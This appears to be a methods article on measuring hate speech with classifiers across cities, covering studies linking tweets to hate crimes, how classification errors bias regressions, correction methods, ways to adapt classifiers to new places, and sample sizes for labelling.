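Relia and colleagues then tested whether the tweets predicted the number of racially motivated hate crimes that each city reported to the FBI. The best predictor was the share of discrimination tweets that were targeted, or targeted / (targeted + self-narration). The last column of the table assumes that the coefficient β applies to the logarithm of the expected number of crimes, as in the paper's other regressions on crime counts.

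| Model | β (standard error) | Extra hate crimes when the targeted share rises by ten points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cities, all variables | 3.431 (0.782) | 41% |
| All cities, selected variables | 2.668 (0.485) | 31% |
| Without seven outlier cities, all variables | 1.934 (0.686) | 21% |
| Without seven outlier cities, selected variables | 1.315 (0.445) | 14% |

The link is statistically significant in every version, but its size depends heavily on seven cities with very high counts, including Phoenix, New York and Los Angeles. The share of all tweets that were targeted discrimination had no significant effect (β = −0.087, p = 0.188), so the link doesn't show that cities with more hate on Twitter had more hate crimes. The effect of this share is hard to interpret, though, because the model includes three variables calculated from the same two counts.

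The models control for population density but not for population, even though larger cities have more crimes of every kind. If the targeted share tended to be higher in larger cities, it would appear to predict hate crimes even with no other link between them.

Police counts are a weak measure of hate crime as well. The number a city reports depends on how many victims come forward and how many cases the police record as hate crimes. Phoenix reported the most hate crimes in the study, 566 in six years, but it also has a special unit for them, which most large cities lack. Twenty-six cities reported nine or fewer. Castleton, Vermont, reported none, yet had the 17th highest share of discrimination tweets.

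The tweets aren't a representative sample of residents' speech either. The study could use only tweets with location information, which shows where someone posted a tweet but may not show where they live.

### How classification errors distort a regression

The share of posts flagged is *f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*, where *f* is the false positive rate, *r* is recall and *p* is the true prevalence of hate speech. Errors that are the same everywhere therefore make real differences look smaller. With a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.5%, any effect on prevalence shrinks to about 70% of its true size. Errors that vary with another variable in the regression are more dangerous because they can create an effect where none exists.

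Suppose prevalence is 0.7% in every city, and a classifier with a recall of 0.70 wrongly flags 1.0% of harmless AAE posts but only 0.4% of other harmless posts. It would then flag 0.95% of all posts in a city where 10% are in AAE, and 1.24% in a city where 60% are. A regression would wrongly indicate that cities with more AAE have more hate, and collecting more tweets would only make this false result look more certain.

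TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023) found distortions like this in real data. They compared Perspective API with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, with an F1 of 0.79, but it was somewhat more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity (a correlation of 0.12). In one regression using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but there was no such link when human labels were used. In another, likes were linked to mentions of identity when human labels were used, but the link disappeared with Perspective's labels.

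In the team's simulations, a 74% accurate classifier whose errors were related to the outcome reversed the sign of an effect. Only one of the 48 published studies the team reviewed had corrected for misclassification.

Highly accurate labels can still produce misleading estimates. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 40% of the time. A simulated drug study in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that annotators with systematic errors gave more misleading results than a less accurate annotator whose errors were random. The random errors only shrank the estimated effect, from a true value of 1.0 to about 0.62.

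### Tweets and hate crimes in Los Angeles County

*Understanding Online Hate Speech as a Motivator and Predictor of Hate Crime* (Cahill, Migacheva and colleagues, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Justice, contains a likely example of such a distortion. It compares 1.8 million geotagged tweets with reported hate crimes in the census tracts of Los Angeles County. The table shows the factor by which the expected number of crimes changed with each additional hate tweet, after controlling for the total number of tweets. The first model compares tracts with one another as well as over time. The second compares each tract only with itself in other years.

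| Type of hate | Between tracts and over time | Within each tract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race (anti-Black tweets) | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Religion | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Each additional tweet that the classifier labeled anti-Black was associated with 37% to 45% fewer racially motivated crimes. Cahill and colleagues suspect that the classifier mistook friendly uses of the n-word by Black users for hate.

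The training data makes this plausible. The team trained the race classifier on only 117 hateful tweets, picked by keyword from the Founta dataset, and 1,000 random tweets from Los Angeles. Its F1 of 0.86 is weak evidence of how it would treat a harmless tweet containing a slur, since few of the random tweets would have contained one. Davidson and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on the Founta data labelled more than 90% of tweets containing the n-word as hate.

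But false positives can't be the whole explanation. Random ones would move the factor towards 1, not well below it. A lasting difference in dialect between neighbourhoods can't explain the result within each tract either, because that model compares a tract only with itself. To produce that result, the friendly tweets would have to become more common in a tract when crimes there became rarer, and nobody checked whether they did. The team collected tweets only from September 2017 to September 2018, so the data cover fewer months of 2017 than of 2018.

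The sexual-orientation classifier probably did worse. It flagged 27,555 tweets, or 1.5% of the county's geotagged tweets, whereas *HateDay* found hate of any kind in only 0.5% of random American tweets.

Another method in the same report, used to identify features of high-risk places within the city of Los Angeles, produced a contrasting result for race. There was more racially motivated crime within 600 metres of a race-related hate tweet. But the 23 features tested did not include the total number of tweets, so the hate tweets may simply have marked busy places.

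### Designs that give a fair comparison

The most direct solution is to label a random sample of posts from every city, ignoring the classifier's flags. *HateDay* compared countries this way, as did Tonneau and colleagues. Labelling enough posts to compare cities is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one city has 50% more hate than another where 0.7% of posts are hateful, a researcher would need about 11,000 labelled posts from each, or 1.1 million for 100 cities.

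A classifier can reduce the number of labels needed if it is used only to help choose which posts to label. Dobi and colleagues sample high-scoring posts more often and then give them less weight, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. The classifier's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In their simulation, this method narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Getting the same improvement without the classifier would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

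Pinterest uses an LLM to label the sample, so false positives are again a problem. People therefore check a random subset of the sample to estimate the LLM's error rates. The company also weights each post by its views and can break down the result by the viewers' country. Researchers comparing cities must likewise choose whether to measure the hate that residents post or the hate that they see.

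Egami and colleagues combine a classifier's labels for all posts with expert labels for a random sample. Each post gets the value

*g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

where *g* is the predicted probability that the post is hateful, *Y* is the expert's label (1 or 0), π is the post's chance of being selected for labelling, and *R* is 1 if it was selected and 0 if not. Suppose that experts label one post in 100. A post with a prediction of 0.2 keeps that value if nobody labels it. If an expert calls it hateful, its value becomes 0.2 + 100 × 0.8 = 80.2, because it stands in for 99 similar posts that nobody checked. These odd values average out to the true prevalence even if the classifier is badly biased, and a regression can use them as its outcome.

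On a toxicity dataset, an LLM with 57% accuracy gave an estimate of toxicity's prevalence that was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, this method removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true prevalence 95% of the time. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so a classifier this inaccurate added almost nothing to the expert labels.

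The method works only if posts from every city compared are available for labelling. It also applies only when hate is the outcome of the regression, whereas both hate-crime studies used it as a predictor. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a method that can be used whether hate is the outcome or a predictor. It models how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the other variables. Of the four methods they tested, only this one worked in all their simulated situations. It corrects labels for individual posts, so a study that compares whole cities would first have to correct each city's total.

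One recommendation is to analyse the human labels first, since they may already answer the question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) supports this. Regressions that used LLM labels without correction found nonexistent effects 30% to 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed effects.

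## Adapting a classifier to a new place

Correcting a city's total does not change how the classifier labels individual posts, so a team that needs those labels to be right in a second city has to adapt the classifier itself. The methods below are ordered by how much local data they need, from none to thousands of labeled posts.

| Method | Local material | Shift it can reduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
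| Train on several datasets | None | Covariate |
| Prompt an LLM with a place name or a definition | A sentence to a page | Concept, and some covariate |
| Write synthetic examples | A list of local targets and topics | Covariate |
| Pretrain further on local posts | Hundreds of thousands of unlabelled posts | Covariate |
| Reset the threshold | Hundreds to a few thousand labelled posts | Prevalence |
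| Fine-tune on local labels | Several thousand labelled posts | All three |

### Several datasets at once

A classifier trained on many datasets is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) rewrote 36 English datasets as questions and answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open LLM with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples. To simulate a new setting, they also trained versions without the training posts from the dataset used for testing. They report most scores as macro-F1.

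| Tasks | Prompted only | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on the target dataset too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| The five that ask only whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

(The second row averages the published scores for those five tasks.) On the yes-or-no tasks, other datasets accounted for just over half of the improvement. Across all 17 tasks they accounted for less than a third, because many of the remaining tasks use categories that only the target dataset defines, such as particular kinds of sexism. More data from other datasets can't resolve these differences in definition. On 6 of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets did worse than no training.

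### A place name, a definition or a checklist

An LLM may already know much local slang and need only to be told where a post comes from. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hate Personified* using CREHate, the set of English posts with separate labels from five countries. They added a sentence before each post saying that someone had made the statement in a given country, then compared the model's answers with that country's labels.

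Agreement rose for all five countries with FlanT5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, tested on 500 of the posts, agreed less with South African and Singaporean annotators than with American, Australian and British ones. Naming a post's language raised GPT-3.5's agreement on posts in Arabic, French, German and Hindi.

The country sentence was usually false, since most of the posts came from American sources. The FlanT5 result therefore shows that a country's name can move a model's labels toward those of that country's annotators. It shows little about whether the model understands posts from there, and the study didn't test city names. Masud and colleagues also found that the models changed their labels when told what percentage of people had called a post hateful. A platform that added local user reports to its prompts would therefore give organised groups a way to get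 posts removed.

Paschalides and colleagues found that a written definition, the natural remedy for concept shift, lowered agreement as often as it raised it. *xList-Hate* asks an LLM ten yes-or-no questions about a post instead of asking directly whether it is hate speech. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, dehumanises it, wishes it harm, or only quotes someone else's hostility. A decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a label. To adopt a second city's rule on hate speech, a team could keep the questions and retrain only the tree, which takes almost no computing.

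The checklist had a higher AUC than a direct question in 37 of 40 comparisons across eight open LLMs and five datasets, with gains of up to 0.20. Some of the improvement may come from better prompts, because each checklist question included an explanation and examples, while the direct question had neither.

The checklist compares less favourably with fine-tuning than the paper suggests. The paper's claim that the checklist is more robust is based mainly on relative AUC, the AUC on a new dataset divided by the AUC on the training dataset. This measure favours methods that score low on the training dataset. With Llama 3 8B trained on one large dataset, relative AUC was 110% for the checklist and 99.5% for the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model had the higher average AUC on the other datasets, 0.887 against 0.816. Fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons.

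The checklist also depends on the LLM's ability to interpret the posts. If the model doesn't recognise "go count your herring" as a taunt, it will answer "no" to every question about hostility, and no decision tree using those answers can flag the post. Answering ten questions per post is also slow. The largest model took 2.7 seconds per post on one graphics card, or about a month for a million posts.

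### Synthetic examples

When a new target of hate appears, a team can have LLMs write the training posts. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) described 2,285 imagined speakers, more than half inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and had eight LLMs write short monologues in their voices about 34 groups. A text counted as hate if at least four of six automated judges labelled it hateful. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on 67,452 of these texts and no human-written posts, averaged an F1 of 77.5% on four benchmarks. Prompting Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 78.6%. However, the researchers had removed offensive posts from the benchmarks, and such posts cause many of the false positives on real feeds.

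Their test on recent topics, such as vaccines, masks and the attack on the US Capitol, is closer to adapting a classifier to a new city. They produced 540 synthetic texts on six topics and fine-tuned three models on them. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.0% to 76.7%, and two RoBERTa classifiers gained 7 and 12 points. Commercial models often missed hate speech on the new topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected only 3% of the hateful posts about age and 1% of those about the Capitol.

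Two things weaken the result. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on 540 texts about older topics, so part of the gain may come from learning the task rather than the topic. The published recall of 3% is also incompatible with the F1 of 34.7% reported for Gemini on the same posts, unless the F1 averages both classes.

The method reduces covariate shift only to the extent that the LLMs can generate local material. They can write about a national controversy, but probably not about a taunt used in only one neighbourhood. The labels also follow the judges' definition of hate speech, so they don't help a classifier learn a city's own definition where the two differ.

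### Unlabelled local posts

Further pretraining trains a language model in the same way it was first trained, but on posts from the new place. Software hides some words in each post, and the model learns to predict them. This teaches it local names and spellings, but not which posts are hateful.

Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, pretrained models on web pages, mainly from forums and comment sections, and then fine-tuned them on labelled posts. Macro-F1 rose by 3.1 points in German, 0.5 in Spanish and 0.3 in English. A version pretrained on four languages beat ordinary BERT by 1.5 points when both were fine-tuned on seven labelled datasets, and by 0.6 with sixteen. The method is therefore most useful where labels are scarce. It can also raise a score without making a classifier fit for local use. Wong's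 model, for example, was trained on New Zealand tweets and still flagged "bugger".

An LLM can label the same unlabelled posts. Dang and colleagues had four LLMs label 240,647 web texts and used human-labelled data to learn how much weight to give each LLM's labels. Adding these labels to human ones raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters by 10.6 points, but that of Qwen2.5-14B by only 0.6. Qwen was one of the four labellers, so the labels gave it little new information. The effect can also differ between languages in ways an average score would not show. In a separate test with BERT models, texts labelled by Qwen alone raised English scores by 7 to 8.5 points but lowered German scores by 1.4 to 3.6 and Vietnamese scores by 1.2 to 2.7.

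### A new threshold

Resetting the threshold takes less work than any other use of local labels. Suppose a team labels 2,000 random posts from the new city and finds that 14 are hateful and 1,986 are harmless. To hold the false positive rate at 0.5%, it sets the threshold so that ten of the harmless posts score above it. If it does the same in the first city, the two false positive rates will be roughly equal, which removes a major source of error from comparisons between the cities. The rates may still differ, because with ten false flags the true rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.93%.

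Fourteen hateful posts are too few for the team to choose a threshold by recall. A new threshold also wouldn't change the order in which the classifier ranks posts. If the classifier scores a local slur lower than ordinary swearing, any threshold that catches the slur will also catch the swearing.

### New labels from local annotators

The strongest case for local labels comes from Nigeria. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a Nigerian location and recruited four annotators, one from each of the country's four largest ethnic groups. Three of them labelled each tweet under detailed guidelines. The 35,976 labelled tweets consist of four samples:

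- 1,607 training tweets found by searching for slurs and the names of groups. About a third were hateful.
- 2,405 training tweets chosen with the help of a classifier. In each of 25 rounds, the annotators labelled 100 tweets from the tenth that it scored highest, and the team retrained it on the results.
- 1,965 test tweets that the models under test had scored highest.
- 29,999 random test tweets, of which only 0.16%, or about 48, were hateful.

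The classifier-assisted rounds found kinds of hate that the keyword search had missed. In that sample, 72.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample and 93.8% in the random sample. The table gives average precision for some of the models.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | High-scoring tweets | Random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (prompted) | GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 3.1% |
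| Undisclosed data | Perspective API | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| HateXplain | XLM-T | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | XLM-T | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | XLM-T | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| NaijaHate | XLM-R | 83.6% | 22.1% |
| NaijaHate | DeBERTaV3 | 85.3% | 29.7% |

XLM-T is XLM-R further pretrained on tweets, so the increase from 0.6% to 22.1% comes mostly from the training labels. Using Nigerian training data was not enough by itself, since the two narrower local datasets barely helped. The study's best result on random tweets was 34%, which the team attributes to combining local labels with further pretraining on Nigerian tweets. Even so, moderators would have to read about ten thousand flagged tweets a day to catch 60% of the hateful ones.

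The same annotators labelled the training and test tweets, which favours models trained on their labels. *HateDay* provides a check on a separate random sample of Nigerian tweets, where the local classifier scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective API and 2.6% for a prompted Llama 3.1. That advantage disappeared on tweets labelled under Twitter's own policy, so a team that changes its labelling rule may need new labels.

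Fine-tuning a classifier on a new place can also make it perform worse in the old one. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual BERT on OLID and moved it to another dataset of English, French and Arabic posts.

| Training | OLID | New English | New French | New Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
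| Then 500 posts in one new language | 0.435 to 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Then half the new dataset, mixed with some OLID posts | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

With 500 new posts, the macro-F1 score on OLID fell by 14 to 36 points, depending on the language, and three runs on the English posts ended at 0.25, 0.37 and 0.69. Mixing in old posts, equal to 30% of the new ones, cut the loss to 4 points. The English gain is smaller than it looks because 88% of those posts were offensive, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.47. With only 50 or 200 English posts, the classifier often learned to flag everything.

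A team that compares two cities should mix posts from the first city into the training data for the second, then test the classifier on posts from both. Ren and colleagues tested only one older model, and a modern LLM might forget less of what it learned from the first city.

### One general model or local labels

Some of these results suggest that local classifiers are only a temporary solution. The best argument for this view is that large models learn from far more local text than any team could label, including slang missing from small classifiers' training data. The main local difference left is the rule for what counts as hate speech, which a city or platform can write in a paragraph. Changing that paragraph is quicker than collecting 4,000 labels, and everyone can read and dispute it. Local classifiers also lose accuracy over time, and most published comparisons test them against LLMs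 that are now obsolete.

The opposing argument is that residents should label the posts because no definition of hate speech covers every case. Someone has to decide whether a given taunt demeans people, and residents know things about their city that are missing from a model's training data. A model is least likely to have learned the rarest insults. A study of what residents consider hateful also needs their own labels, regardless of how the policy defines hate speech.

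| If a general model is enough | If local labels are indispensable | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better LLMs catch up with local classifiers on random posts | Local classifiers stay ahead | Local labels won by a wide margin in Nigeria, but against GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-5.1 had very low precision on random tweets |
| A written rule brings labels into line | Written rules leave too much out | Definitions helped smaller models as often as they hurt. A country's name helped one model for all five countries |
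| Large models gain little from more labels | Labels from the target keep helping | Machine-made labels added 0.6 points to a 14-billion-parameter model. The target's own labels added 5 points to a 4-billion-parameter one on yes-or-no tasks |

The synthetic-data experiment does not clearly support either side. Prompted models missed most of the hate on some new topics, yet texts that other LLMs had written and labelled helped smaller models find it. The LLMs apparently contained the relevant knowledge, but a short prompt did not bring it out. This favours general models in the long run, but not the simple method of prompting one with a policy.

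The general model could well be better at classifying individual posts, but none of these studies gave a leading 2026 model a detailed local policy and tested it on random posts from one city. Even if a team no longer needs local labels for training, it still needs them for testing, because it can't know a model's recall in a city until someone who understands the posts has labelled a random sample of them.

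### How many posts to label in a second city

Suppose a classifier has a recall of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 1% in its first city, and a team wants to measure both in a second. To estimate recall *R* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, at a prevalence of *p*, it needs roughly

random posts = 1.96² × *R* × (1 − *R*) / (*d*² × *p*)

The part without *p* comes to 81 hateful posts for a margin of ten percentage points and 323 for a margin of five. The table uses prevalences from *HateDay* to convert these counts into numbers of random posts.

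| Prevalence | Recall to within 10 points | Recall to within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (India) | 4,800 | 19,000 |
| 0.7% (average) | 11,600 | 46,100 |
| 0.5% (United States) | 16,200 | 64,600 |
| 0.3% (Nigeria) | 27,000 | 107,700 |
| 0.2% (Kenya) | 40,500 | 161,500 |

Estimating the false positive rate takes far fewer posts than estimating recall, because nearly every post is harmless. The 11,600 posts in the second row would be enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.18 percentage points. The usual survey sample of about 385 responses, which gives a margin of five points, would be useless for estimating recall here, since 385 random posts would contain about three hateful ones.

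The team could proceed in these steps:

1. Write the rule and train three residents to apply it, using practice posts that won't count.
2. Draw posts at random from the city, without keywords, and label 2,000 of them. If 14 are hateful, the prevalence is probably between 0.4% and 1.2%, which is enough to choose a row in the table.
3. Label the rest. At 0.7% and a margin of ten points, three annotators make 34,800 decisions, or 348 hours of work at 100 posts an hour.
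4. Check every post that the majority called hateful. If the majority wrongly labels just one harmless post in 1,000, about 12 harmless posts join the 81 hateful ones. The classifier will rightly pass nearly all of them, and its recall will appear to be 61% instead of 70%.
5. Calculate recall and the false positive rate, and compare them with rates measured in the same way in the first city. If each recall has a margin of ten points, the difference between them has a margin of 14, so a smaller gap may be chance.

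Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately saves some of this work. From 100,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier would flag about 1,480. Labelling 400 of those and 8,700 of the unflagged posts gives the same margin of error for recall with a fifth fewer labels, and estimates the false positive rate to within 0.07 percentage points. The team must weight the two groups by their true sizes, or it will greatly overestimate recall.

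The team's next step depends on the errors. If the classifier flags more harmless posts than before but still ranks the hateful ones near the top, a new threshold may be enough. If it misses local insults, the team needs training labels, which it can collect in rounds as in Nigeria. In either case, the team should use one set of posts to choose the threshold or train the model, and another to measure the error rates. A team that only wants the city's total number of hateful posts can keep the classifier unchanged and use the measured error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction.
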